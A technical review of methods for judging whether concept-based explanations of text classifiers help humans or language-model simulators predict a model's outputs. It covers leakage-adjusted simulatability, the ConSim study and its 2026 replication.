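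Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that allows for it. They trained a small language model, T5, as the simulator, and had it predict each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator is right from the explanation alone. For item *i*, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the simulator is right with both and *bᵢ* be 1 if it is right with the input alone (otherwise they are 0). The score is

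LAS₀ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over items whose explanation does not leak

LAS₁ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over items whose explanation leaks

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. On those 80 items, the simulator gets 60 right without the explanation and 76 with it, so LAS₁ = 16/80 = 0.20. On the other 20, it gets 12 right without the explanation and 10 with it, so LAS₀ = −2/20 = −0.10. The leakage-adjusted score is the average of the two, 0.05. The plain gain in accuracy, from 72 to 86 out of 100, is 0.14, which doesn't show that the explanations lowered accuracy on the items where they didn't leak the answer.

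The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Hase and colleagues tested explanations of answers to common-sense questions. The simulator was right 92.3 per cent of the time with explanations from a single model that predicts and explains together, and 90.1 per cent of the time with explanations that people had written. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human-written ones scored 14.7.

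A good explanation often implies the answer, so leakage is not in itself a fault. By the simulator's estimate, human explanations leaked the answer for about 85 per cent of the common-sense questions and about 97 per cent of the items in a second task, judging how two sentences relate. The remaining 3 per cent of items in the second task determine half of the score for human explanations, so that score is sensitive to a few unusual cases.

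To check T5 against people, three of the researchers took its place as the simulator for 600 items. Their judgements had a rank correlation with T5's of 0.53 on leakage, but only 0.29 on whether an explanation had helped on a given item. In a separate survey, crowd workers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked, and leakage predicted the ratings better than any other measure of the simulator's success. One reason ratings are a poor guide may be that people like an explanation because it makes the answer obvious.

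A concept explanation for a single text can leak the model's prediction in the same way. If it shows a large positive weight for "dentist", the reader can predict "dentist" without looking at the concepts.

### Telling useful explanations from useless ones

Colin and colleagues studied attribution methods for image classifiers, which highlight regions of an image instead of words. Their results may not carry over to concepts or text, but with 1,150 participants the study could detect differences between methods that Hase and Bansal's smaller sample would have missed. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, which removes the practice effect. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations.

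One group studied the images without any explanations. A control group got maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the model, in case people simply pay more attention when an image comes with a map. For each method, the researchers computed

utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

and combined the three rounds into one score. A score of 1 means no benefit.

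The explanations helped most with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, people who had studied heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people without explanations and 61 per cent for the control group. Grad-CAM's utility was 1.34. On leaves from two plant families, the best methods reached a utility of 1.13, and Grad-CAM was not significantly better than no explanation. None of the six methods helped on two species of fox that the model often confused, where utility ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

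The same study casts doubt on using faithfulness alone to choose a method. Colin and colleagues computed a common deletion score, which measures how far the model's output falls when the most important pixels are removed. Methods that scored well were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. The fox example shows why this may be. A heat map can show that the ears matter, but when both species' ears look much alike, people need to know *what* about the ears matters. This is a reason to try concept-based explanations, although Colin and colleagues did not test any.

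### How many concepts people can use

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) asked people to predict an image model's output from concepts. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, so participants had to decide which concepts were present in an image and then work out which class the weights favoured. Different versions used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and another showed ten example images instead. The study puts the practical upper limit at 32 concepts or fewer, although many methods use hundreds or thousands.

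The prediction task used at most 32 concepts. Concepts may be easier or harder to recognise in text than in images, so the exact limit may not apply to text. The 20 concepts in Le Bail's comparison of text classifiers would fall within it. An autoencoder with thousands of concepts would need a way to select the few that matter before its explanation could be tested this way.

### Few studies of concept explanations for text

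Few studies have tested whether concept-based explanations help people predict a text model's outputs. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work applying simulatability to concept-based explanations. They overlooked the image study with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, but their claim seems close to right for text.

A few months later, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a small study in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They had built ECO-Concept, a classifier that learns its own concepts while language models check whether the concepts are understandable. The study had 24 participants and compared ECO-Concept with three other methods on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. One of those methods, ProtoTEx, explains a prediction with typical training examples.

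| | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

All four methods appear to help, but the design breaks most of Hase and Bansal's rules. When participants predicted the model's output for a text, they saw the explanation for that same text, including how much each concept contributed to each class, so much of the gain could be leakage. The models were right on 80 to 90 per cent of the texts, so participants could score well by guessing the true label. And in the round without explanations, participants classified the texts themselves instead of predicting the model, so the two rounds differ in more than the explanations.

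The ranking is also uncertain. Three people judged each text, so each method received 60 answers per dataset. ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL is therefore only one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news. A convincing test would separate the study texts from the test texts, balance the model's right and wrong predictions, and use different participants for each method.

### Cost and trained stand-ins

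Such a test can be inexpensive if the task is small. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for five to eight minutes and put the cost at $50 per method and scenario, but their participants only chose between two classes of images. Biographies take longer to read than images take to view, and more classes require more examples. Each additional extraction method or type of label also needs new participants, because people who have learned how a model behaves from one set of explanations would bring that knowledge to the next.

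People also differ in ways unrelated to the explanations. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to predict, and Colin's team let people look back at the study images for this reason. Screening out careless participants helps, but the result then describes only those who passed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only 367 in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions.

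*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes SimEvals, algorithms that stand in for human participants, to reduce the number of human studies. Researchers train an algorithm on the information a participant would see, including the explanations, and measure how well it answers the study's questions on new cases. The paper tests SimEvals on forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and finding faults in a model, and reports that their scores identified which explanations would help people. SimEvals are meant to screen explanations so that only promising ones go on to a study with people.

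A trained algorithm can exploit numerical patterns that no reader would notice, much like the extra network in the completeness score, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help people. A low score is a better reason to drop an explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the algorithm can learn only from its training data. For example, it has to learn from those data that "tooth" and "dentist" are related. A human participant already knows this, and the kind of language model that *ConSim* uses as its simulator has already learned it.

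## Comparing with language-model simulators in ConSim

A language model that already connects teeth with dentists can act as the simulator without special training. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They report testing 24,560 experimental settings, with 20 questions each, for about $7 in total. That comes to roughly 490,000 answers, compared with the 2,166 that Hase and Bansal collected from people. With so many answers, Poché's team could vary the extraction method, the naming method, the explained model and the dataset in one study.

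### Three phases

In the initial phase, the simulator gets a description of the task and a list of the classes. Some prompts also include the global explanation, which lists the important concepts and their weights for each class. In the learning phase, the simulator reads 20 texts with the explained model's answers, and in some prompts a local explanation of each answer. In the evaluation phase, it reads 20 new texts and predicts the model's answer to each. It never gets explanations for the new texts, because those explanations could reveal the answers. Its score is the accuracy of its predictions.

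There are five types of prompt:

| Prompt | Global explanation | 20 examples with the model's answers | Local explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without examples | no | no | no |
| Global explanation only | yes | no | no |
| Baseline with examples | no | yes | no |
| Global explanation and examples | yes | yes | no |
| Global and local explanations and examples | yes | yes | yes |

The study needs two baselines because examples alone can teach the simulator something about the model. Comparing the last two prompts with the baseline that has the same examples avoids crediting the explanations with improvements that come from the examples.

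For each dataset and explained model, Poché and colleagues choose 40 texts that cover the classes evenly. The model is right on 20 of them and wrong on the other 20. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, a simulator that ignores the model and always gives the true class will predict the model's answer correctly about half the time. But Hase and Bansal balanced the test set, while Poché and colleagues balance all 40 texts and then split them at random. The 20 test texts will usually include between 8 and 12 of the model's mistakes, so the same strategy can score between 40 and 60 per cent. This affects every method equally because they all use the same texts.

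### The biography prompt

The example of the dentist and the Indian place names comes from a complete prompt that Poché and colleagues published. The model being explained is a version of T5 that sorts biographies into ten professions, and the concepts come from NMF. The instructions tell the simulator that it is a classifier and ask for the class of each text. They do not mention that it should predict another model's answers.

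The global explanation follows, listing 15 concepts with their top words and then the concepts that matter for each profession. Five of the ten professions have only one concept, whose words describe the job itself. For "photographer", these are "photography", "photographer", "shoots", "photographers" and "portraits". This gives a simulator little new information, since it would associate photography with photographers anyway. The unexpected entries are more informative. For example, a concept with the words "faith", "elizabeth", "henry", "kelly" and "london" counts towards "teacher", and one with "paris", "mit", "france" and "vincent" counts towards both "surgeon" and "physician".

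The weights appear as signs because the researchers considered language models poor at comparing numbers. In preliminary tests, signs also worked better than numbers or words such as "high" and "low". But signs give less detail. Every global weight in this prompt is a single plus, which covers everything from 5 to 30 per cent. The simulator would therefore receive the same prompt even if dental vocabulary counted almost six times as much as Indian names towards "dentist".

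In the learning phase, the simulator's input includes the classifier's prediction of "professor" for a woman who brings people together to design products. The local explanation lists four concepts, two of them about psychology and teaching. This explanation could be useful because few people would guess "professor" from that description.

Another local explanation is hard to reconcile with the global one. The classifier predicted "surgeon" for a man with Alport syndrome, a genetic condition, but the two concepts that generally count towards "surgeon" both have a minus sign here. NMF's concept values are never negative, so if the rest of the model were linear, a concept that raises the score for "surgeon" in one text could not lower it in another. Either the last part of this T5 model is not linear or the signs refer to some other class, and the simulator has no way to determine which.

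One test biography is about a Dr Shaileshwar Kumar, who practises at a dental clinic in Rajdanga. The simulator's answer is "dentist". Both of the concepts for "dentist" support this answer, but the words "Dental Clinic" are enough to predict it without an explanation. Another biography is about a man who practises at a weight-loss clinic in Buffalo, and the simulator's answer is "physician". Explanations have more chance to help with texts like this one, because "surgeon" would also have been a reasonable answer.

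### Replacing the class names

Poché and colleagues ran every type of prompt a second time with anonymised classes to make the simulator depend more on the explanations. "Surgeon" becomes Class_0 and "photographer" becomes Class_1, for example. The simulator can still infer that Dr Kumar is a dentist, but it can't answer until it identifies which label means "dentist". A global explanation helps by showing that the concept with the words "dentistry" and "teeth" counts towards Class_8.

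The 20 examples give the same information less reliably. With ten professions there are only about two examples per class, and the classifier is wrong on about half of them. The problem is worse for film reviews, which have only two classes. A positive review that the classifier gets wrong appears as an example of the negative class. Each anonymised class therefore has about as many positive examples as negative ones, which gives the simulator little evidence of which label means "positive". A concept with words such as "awful" and "worst" would show which label is which.

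### What the study varied

*ConSim* uses four datasets. One contains biographies from the ten most frequent professions in *Bias in Bios*, two contain film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), and the last contains tweets labelled with one of four emotions. Some datasets were too small for the extraction methods to converge well, so the researchers also extracted concepts from fragments of the texts, split at punctuation marks.

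ConSim explains five models: DistilBERT and T5, trained on each dataset; the "positive" versions of both; and Llama-3-8B, which classifies by following instructions. It extracts concepts with NMF, ICA, PCA, SVD and a sparse autoencoder, and includes a baseline, suggested by the paper's reviewers, that treats neurons as concepts. It names the concepts either by their top words or by aligning them with labels proposed by OpenAI's o1 model.

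ConSim repeats part of its study with two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as simulators. This part covers biographies and tweets, the two positive models, and prompts without local explanations.

### Whether language models predict as people do

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues provide the main evidence that a language model can replace a human participant. They repeated part of a user study by Celar and Byrne with seven language models, including GPT-4o-mini, as the participants. The study was about an app that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit, or whether a chemical is safe. It compared causal explanations, which give the reason for a prediction, with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were for 16 cases, then predicted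 the app's answers for 16 new cases and stated their confidence.

The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions. How well they matched people depended on the model, on whether it had access to its earlier answers, and on how much its answers varied between runs.

Poché and colleagues cite this study as showing high correlations with human performance. That is a generous reading of a single study that used short lists of facts, such as a driver's weight and number of drinks, and involved no concepts or text classifier. Elsewhere they are more careful, acknowledging that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order and presenting their results as a reason to invest in human studies.

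### Twenty answers per score

Each answer is worth five percentage points, so a simulator can score 65 or 70 per cent but nothing in between. If its true accuracy is 70 per cent, the standard error of one score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

and scores between 50 and 90 per cent would be unremarkable. The gains that explanations produce are usually much smaller than that.

Using the same texts for all methods reduces the noise in comparisons between two methods. Suppose the simulator does equally well with two explanations on 16 of the 20 texts, and is right with only one of them on each of the other four. If chance alone decides which one, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √4 / 20, again 0.10. The two methods then have a 3 in 8 chance of tying and a 1 in 2 chance of differing by exactly ten points.

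One pair of scores is therefore very weak evidence of which method is better. The researchers used five different selections of texts for each dataset and model, which gives 100 answers and lowers the standard error of an accuracy near 70 per cent to about 0.05. Beyond that, they relied on pooling results from many settings, each a combination of dataset, explained model, selection of texts, type of prompt and other factors.

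### Ranking methods by votes

Averaging raw scores over settings can mislead because random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time with ten professions but 50 per cent of the time with two kinds of review. Poché and colleagues therefore treat each setting as a voter that ranks the explanation methods by score. They combine these rankings with Copeland's voting rule, which compares the methods in pairs and ranks them by how many of these contests they win.

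Here is an invented example with three methods and five settings.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

In each setting, a method gets two points for scoring higher than its rival and one for a tie. Against B, method A wins three settings, ties one and loses one, which gives it 7 points out of 10, a win rate of 70 per cent. Against C, A wins four settings and loses one, for a win rate of 80 per cent. B's win rate against C is 70 per cent. A method beats a rival if its win rate against that rival is at least 50 per cent, so A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, although C has the highest average score.

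C's average depends on its large lead in the first setting, which counts as only one vote in the ranking. Counting votes protects the ranking from a single unusual dataset but discards the size of every difference. Win rates of 51 and 90 per cent count equally as victories, so interpreting the ranks also requires the win rates and the average differences in score.

### The rankings

The first table gives *ConSim*'s results for GPT-4o-mini over all settings. The last two columns compare each method with the no-explanation baseline.

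| Method | Rank | Win rate | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 65% | +7.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 (tied) | 57% | +3.9 |
| ICA | 2 (tied) | 57% | +3.5 |
| Neurons-as-concepts | 4 | 53% | +2.1 |
| No explanation | 5 | – | – |
| PCA | 6 | 47% | −1.8 |
| SVD | 7 | 44% | −2.8 |

With PCA or SVD, the simulator did slightly worse on average than with no explanation. Results varied widely, with standard deviations between 12 and 15 points across settings.

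The ranks within each dataset show how much depends on the task.

| Method | Biographies | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| ICA | 3 | 3 (tied) | 4 (tied) | 3 |
| Neurons-as-concepts | 4 | 3 (tied) | 4 (tied) | 2 |
| No explanation | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Every method, even PCA and SVD, ranks above the no-explanation baseline on the biographies, but only NMF does on IMDB. NMF's first place is the most stable result, while the order of the sparse autoencoder, ICA and neurons-as-concepts changes between datasets.

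Poché and colleagues compared two ways of naming concepts, top words and aligned labels, on the three best extraction methods. Top words came first on all four datasets and for all three simulators. Aligned labels ranked higher only for the ordinary T5, and on IMDB they were worse than no explanation. NMF ranked first alone with top words, but tied with the autoencoder and neurons-as-concepts when aligned labels were used. The tie may be because all the methods then draw on the same list of o1's labels, which can hide differences between their concepts.

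NMF ranked first with all three simulators. With the two Gemini models, its average gain over no explanation was 14.3 and 15.7 points, about twice its gain in the full study with GPT-4o-mini. Part of the difference is probably due to the smaller set of settings, which leaves out the film reviews, where explanations helped least. PCA ranked above the no-explanation baseline with all three simulators, and SVD did so with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Poché and colleagues write that PCA and SVD are below both baselines in this part of the study too.

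### Explanations help mainly when the names are hidden

The overall figures combine prompts with real class names and prompts with anonymised ones, but the results for the two are very different. This table shows the average gain in points over the matching baseline for the three best extraction methods, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator.

| Prompt | Real class names | Anonymised classes |
|---|---|---|
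| Global explanation only | +1.7 | +15.0 |
| Global explanation and examples | −0.3 | +5.8 |
| Global and local explanations and examples | −0.5 | +4.4 |

The explanations produced clear gains only when the class names were anonymised. With real names, they made practically no difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini then does not use the concepts, presumably classifying the texts itself instead.

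The 15-point gain is a weak measure of how much the explanations help, because the simulator in that baseline is given neither explanations nor examples. Without any information about what the labels mean, its predictions are guesses. The 5.8-point gain is a better estimate, since the simulator is given 20 examples both with and without explanations. Even this gain may come partly from information about what the labels mean rather than how the model behaves. The 2026 replication of *ConSim* examined this weakness of anonymisation.

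When the classes were anonymised, the simulator scored 3 points higher with only a global explanation (a page of concepts) than with only 20 examples of the model's actual answers. Adding local explanations to the global one didn't help, and lowered the score by 1.6 points with anonymised classes. Contradictions like the one in the "surgeon" example may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested this.

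These results also mean that *ConSim* mostly ranks extraction methods by how much they help a simulator that doesn't know the class names. Half of the prompts use real names, and the methods can hardly differ on those. If NMF beat no explanation 50 per cent of the time on that half, it would have to do so about 80 per cent of the time on the anonymised half to reach 65 per cent overall.

### Faithfulness and complexity

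Poché and colleagues also computed eleven other measures for the same concepts and correlated them with the simulation scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the methods in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order.

Concepts that preserve more of what the model computes tend to help the simulator more. All four measures of faithfulness correlated positively with how much the concepts helped. The correlation was highest, at 0.46, for how closely the class probabilities computed from the concepts match the model's own. It was 0.42 for the same comparison using raw class scores, 0.39 for the accuracy of the rebuilt activations, and 0.28 for Yeh and colleagues' completeness score.

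Methods that reconstruct activations more accurately tend to support better simulation, but PCA and SVD reconstruct them very well and rank last. The correlation is moderate, which leaves room for such exceptions. PCA and SVD also give the best reconstruction only for a given number of concepts, and that number varied between methods.

The seven measures of complexity gave mixed results:

| Measure | Correlation |
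|---|---|
| Share of concepts active in a typical text | −0.62 |
| Number of concepts active in a typical text | −0.38 |
| Total number of concepts | −0.08 |
| Similarity between concept directions | 0.07 |
| Share of concepts important enough to show | 0.11 |
| Number of concepts important enough to show | 0.20 |
| Covariance between concept values | 0.22 |

Poché and colleagues summarise this as a negative correlation with complexity and conclude that simulatability reflects a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. Only the first two measures support that summary. Both measure sparsity, and the one with the stronger correlation is the share of concepts that are active, not their number. A method with 10 of its 20 concepts active has a share of 0.5, while one with 20 of 500 active has a share of 0.04, even though twice as many concepts are active. The number of concepts in the prompt,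 which determines how much the simulator has to read, correlates weakly in the other direction. A few extra concepts apparently don't make the task harder for a language model. People might react differently, so this result is a poor guide to how long an explanation for human readers should be.

According to ConSim, NMF and sparse autoencoders rank well because their concepts are non-negative and only a few are active at once. PCA and SVD instead squeeze the information about all the texts into as few dimensions as possible. The researchers suggest that a good concept space would use only a few concepts for any one text but spread the information over all the concepts in the space.

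This fits how the simulator uses an explanation. A non-negative concept needs only one list of words, and a text either has the concept or doesn't. An SVD concept needs two lists, one for each end, so the simulator must determine which end a text belongs to before it can use the weight.

ICA doesn't fit this account well. Its values can be negative, and Le Bail and colleagues counted its concepts as active in every text, but it tied with the autoencoder over all settings. The correlations can't settle the question either, because the six ways of building a concept space differ in much more than sparsity. A direct test would be to train the same autoencoder several times with different sparsity settings and compare the simulation scores.

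### How fair is NMF's first place?

NMF needs non-negative activations, so Poché and colleagues could run it only on the two models that have them. They ran the other methods on all five.

This explains why NMF's average lead on the positive models is smallest over neurons-as-concepts, which came fourth overall, even though the autoencoder and ICA shared second place. NMF leads neurons-as-concepts by 1.0 point, the autoencoder by 2.6 and ICA by 4.2, so neurons-as-concepts must have beaten the autoencoder by about 1.6 points on these models. Over all five models, the autoencoder was ahead of neurons-as-concepts by 1.8 points. If each model contributed equally, its lead on the three unmodified models must have been about 4 points.

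The overall ranking combines two different rankings. On models with non-negative activations, NMF and the plain neurons used as concepts are close together at the top, and the neurons came first on the positive DistilBERT. NMF is not used on unmodified models, where the autoencoder and ICA lead. Much of NMF's apparent benefit may come from altering the model, because training with a ReLU already gives the neurons the properties that the researchers credit for NMF's success. That supports their hypothesis about non-negative concepts but weakens the case for NMF as a method.

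NMF's lead of one point over neurons-as-concepts is also uncertain. The difference between the two has a standard deviation of 8.3 points across the 480 settings, which combine two models, four datasets, five selections of texts, two naming methods and six types of prompt. If the settings were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 0.4 points, and the lead would be statistically significant. But the settings use only 40 different sets of test texts, and results on the same texts are probably correlated. In the worst case, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, which is larger than the lead.

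The rule for choosing which concepts to show may also disadvantage neurons-as-concepts on the unmodified models. The prompt includes a concept only if it has at least 5 per cent of the total weight for some class, so no class can have more than 20 concepts. If the weight were spread evenly among the 768 neurons in DistilBERT's activations, each would have about 0.13 per cent. The prompt would then show no concepts, and the simulator would do no better than without an explanation. On the unmodified DistilBERT and T5, neurons-as-concepts ranks just below the no-explanation baseline. The rule keeps prompts short, but it favours methods that concentrate the weight in a few concepts.

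The researchers chose the number of concepts separately for each method and dataset, from seven options between 3 and 500. They used two extra sets of 40 texts for this, so a lucky choice does not inflate the final scores. Tuning the number for each method is arguably fairer than giving every method the same 20 concepts, as Le Bail and colleagues did. But the methods did not all have the same options, because NMF and ICA sometimes took too long with many concepts and neurons-as-concepts has no number to adjust. The ranking also applies to methods tuned for simulation, so someone who picks the number by habit may get a different order, especially since the best number was often very high.

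The sparse autoencoder's results, by contrast, are probably underestimates, according to Poché and colleagues, because it follows a 2023 recipe with an L1 penalty and lacks later improvements. The study does not include TopK or Matryoshka autoencoders, which did better in other comparisons. The sparse autoencoder still tied for second place, which is a good result for an outdated design that is difficult to train.

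A fairer comparison would use a form of NMF that works on ordinary activations. In their 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues used Semi-NMF on unmodified models, and a plain autoencoder ranked first. They also changed the simulator and the explained models, so the change in activations may not be the only reason Semi-NMF did not keep NMF's lead.

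## The 2026 replication of ConSim and the shortcuts it found

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication of *ConSim*, titled *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Two of the original researchers, Antonin Poché and Fanny Jourdan, took part, so the replication is not independent, but its conclusions count against their own method. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that a language-model simulator can score well in two ways that have little to do with the quality of the explanations. The simulator can classify the texts itself if the class names are visible. If the names are hidden, an explanation can raise the score merely by revealing which label stands for which class.

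Both problems affect the method's users as well as those who study it. DEEL's *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, the page from which users download *Interpreto*, recommends ConSim for evaluating all the steps of a concept explanation together. *Interpreto* does not yet have a separate measure for the descriptions or the weights.

### What stayed the same and what changed

The replication keeps ConSim's three phases, extraction methods, and types of prompt with real and anonymised class names. It also keeps the even split between texts the classifier gets right and texts it gets wrong, but changes most other things.

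| | ConSim | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Explained models | Five, four of them trained for the study | One ready-made classifier per dataset |
| Datasets | Four | Six |
| Non-negative method | NMF, on altered models | Semi-NMF, on unaltered models |
| Selections of texts | Five | Fifty, in ten groups of five |
| Simulators | GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models | Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 |
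| Explanations | Concepts | Concepts, word attributions and written rationales |

Each score is now based on 100 predictions instead of 20. Two of the datasets, the biographies and a collection of comments called GoEmotions, have 28 classes each, which is far too many to learn from 20 examples. Poché and colleagues therefore picked groups of three classes that the classifier often confuses, such as dentist, physician and surgeon, or anger, annoyance and neutral. They used four such groups from the biographies and two from GoEmotions. With the other four datasets, this makes ten equally weighted settings, so the averages lean towards classes that are hard to tell apart.

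The researchers also rewrote the prompt. The new version puts each example next to the classifier's answer and the local explanation, replaces the plus and minus signs with phrases such as "Highly supportive", and asks about one new text at a time. With Qwen as the simulator, scores rose significantly for eight of the ten types of prompt. Results from the two versions had a correlation of 0.87, so the choice of prompt changed the level of the scores more than their order. The researchers also tried labels written by a language model, which *ConSim* had left for later work. Top words scored significantly higher than these labels on five of the six types of concept prompt.

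The rationales are short justifications of the classifiers' answers. Two small language models wrote them, not the classifiers, so the rationales are only guesses at the classifiers' reasons. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by contrast, the model that answers a question also writes the rationale. The replication's results on rationales are therefore weak evidence about a model's explanations of its own answers.

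### The order survives but the gains are small

With the original prompt and the four datasets closest to ConSim's, the plain sparse autoencoder came first, followed by ICA and Semi-NMF. All three ranked above the no-explanation baseline, and PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom. With the new prompt and all six datasets, Semi-NMF and ICA swapped places. The broad order therefore holds for different classifiers and a different simulator.

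These rankings combine prompts that use real class names with prompts that use anonymised ones, and most of the visible difference between methods comes from the anonymised prompts. With real names alone, the autoencoder leads each of the other five methods by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points, which is at most one more correct prediction in about 55 texts. Among those five, the only significant difference is between ICA and SVD.

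The next table compares each type of explanation with the matching no-explanation baseline, using real class names. The concepts come from the autoencoder and the attributions from LIME, the top-ranked methods of their kind. "Gain" and "loss" mark significant differences, and a dash means no significant difference.

| Simulator | Global concepts only | Global concepts and examples | Global and local concepts and examples | Attributions | Rationales |
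|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | gain | gain | gain | gain | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | gain | – | gain | – | – |
| Phi-4 | gain | gain | gain | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | loss | loss | loss | loss |

Concepts usually add one to three points to the first three simulators' average scores of about 64 to 68 per cent. Rationales never help significantly. The test also cannot rank the ten attribution methods. LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant.

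Every kind of explanation lowered Llama's average below what it reached with the 20 examples alone. Poché and colleagues remark that Llama is the weakest of the four models and that one could dismiss its results, in which case the other three largely agree. Dismissing them after seeing the results would be risky. One sign of Llama's weakness is its lower agreement with the explained model, which is also the score the experiment measures.

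### Classifying the texts instead of predicting the model

In the simplest baseline, the simulator gets a description of the task and the class names, without any examples, classifier answers or explanations. It nevertheless scores above 0.7 on several datasets. To see what that means, let *r* be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and *w* the share of the classifier's errors that it matches. Half of the texts are errors, so

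score = ½r + ½w

A simulator that always gives the true class has r = 1 and w = 0, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator with r = 1 needs w = 0.4. One that matches fewer of the correct answers must match more of the errors, so with r = 0.9 it needs w = 0.5. A score of 0.7 therefore means that the simulator matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its answers.

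A simulator that always predicted the true class would not get such a score. The simulator must be making many of the same mistakes as the classifier, presumably because unclear texts mislead both in the same way. If a surgeon's biography mentions patients and a hospital but no operations, both are likely to answer "physician". Balancing the texts the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong removes the advantage of predicting the true class, but a simulator can still score higher by making the same mistakes on unclear texts.

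Film reviews show the opposite pattern. On IMDB, all four simulators gave the true class for more than 90 per cent of the reviews when they had no examples, with or without a global explanation. Their agreement with the classifier was only 45 to 53 per cent across all types of prompt. With two classes, this is almost inevitable. If a simulator gives the true class for a share *a* of the reviews in each half, its score is

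½a + ½(1 − a) = ½

whatever *a* is. To do better than 0.5, the simulator must be less accurate on the reviews that the classifier gets wrong than on the others, and the explanations did not help it pick those out.

Poché and colleagues also compared individual predictions. Averaged over simulators and datasets, any two types of prompt, including the baseline with only class names, led to the same answer for 77 to 90 per cent of the texts. Qwen, Gemma and Phi agreed with each other on about 85 per cent of their predictions.

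The group of dentists, physicians and surgeons provides further evidence. Qwen's average score over the three types of concept prompt was 0.712 with both the autoencoder's explanations and SVD's, even though the autoencoder's leading concept for "dentist" is "dental", which one would expect to be more useful than SVD's "academic".

The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, where even the classifier has an F1 score of only 0.541. Baseline scores are lower there, which leaves more room for improvement, and general knowledge helps less in deciding whether a comment expresses anger or annoyance.

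### Telling the simulator to imitate

Perhaps the simulators classified the texts themselves because the prompt told them to. Poché and colleagues tested this with a third prompt, which told Qwen to reproduce another classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" and labelled the example answers as the model's predictions. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and scores generally fell.

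The researchers don't explain the drop. The instruction may encourage the simulator to depart from its own reading without making clear when it should. Balog and Bakken (2026) found a similar failure in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*. They told language models to answer reading questions as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader would, and warned them that the pupil might make mistakes. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 got 69 per cent right, while the six models got between 96 and 99 per cent. Limiting how many statements from the text the model could use when answering narrowed the gap. If that result carries over, getting a simulator to predict someone else's errors requires restricting what it can do, not just instructing it.

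### Does the simulator ignore the explanations?

Poché and colleagues propose the "shortcut hypothesis" that the simulator's predictions depend mainly on its prior knowledge of the task and that explanations change them only slightly. They say their evidence is consistent with this hypothesis but does not establish that the simulator does not use the explanations. The explanations may instead contain little beyond the simulator's prior knowledge.

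The dentist example fits both accounts. A concept that links "teeth" to dentists adds almost nothing for a language model that already makes that connection. SVD's academic concept is less obvious, but it may matter for only a few of the biographies. The two explanations could therefore score the same because neither helps much here, even if the simulator considers both.

The agreement between prompts also allows for explanations that change many predictions but hardly affect the score. If 16 of 100 answers in a two-class task change when the simulator gets an explanation, and the score rises by two points, then nine answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Llama's losses also suggest that explanations influence predictions, since an explanation that a simulator ignored completely could not make its predictions worse.

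A more direct test would be to give the simulator a deliberately false explanation, such as one in which dental vocabulary counts towards "surgeon". If its predictions stayed the same, the simulator would not be using the explanations. If they changed to match the false explanation, the problem would more likely be in the real explanations.

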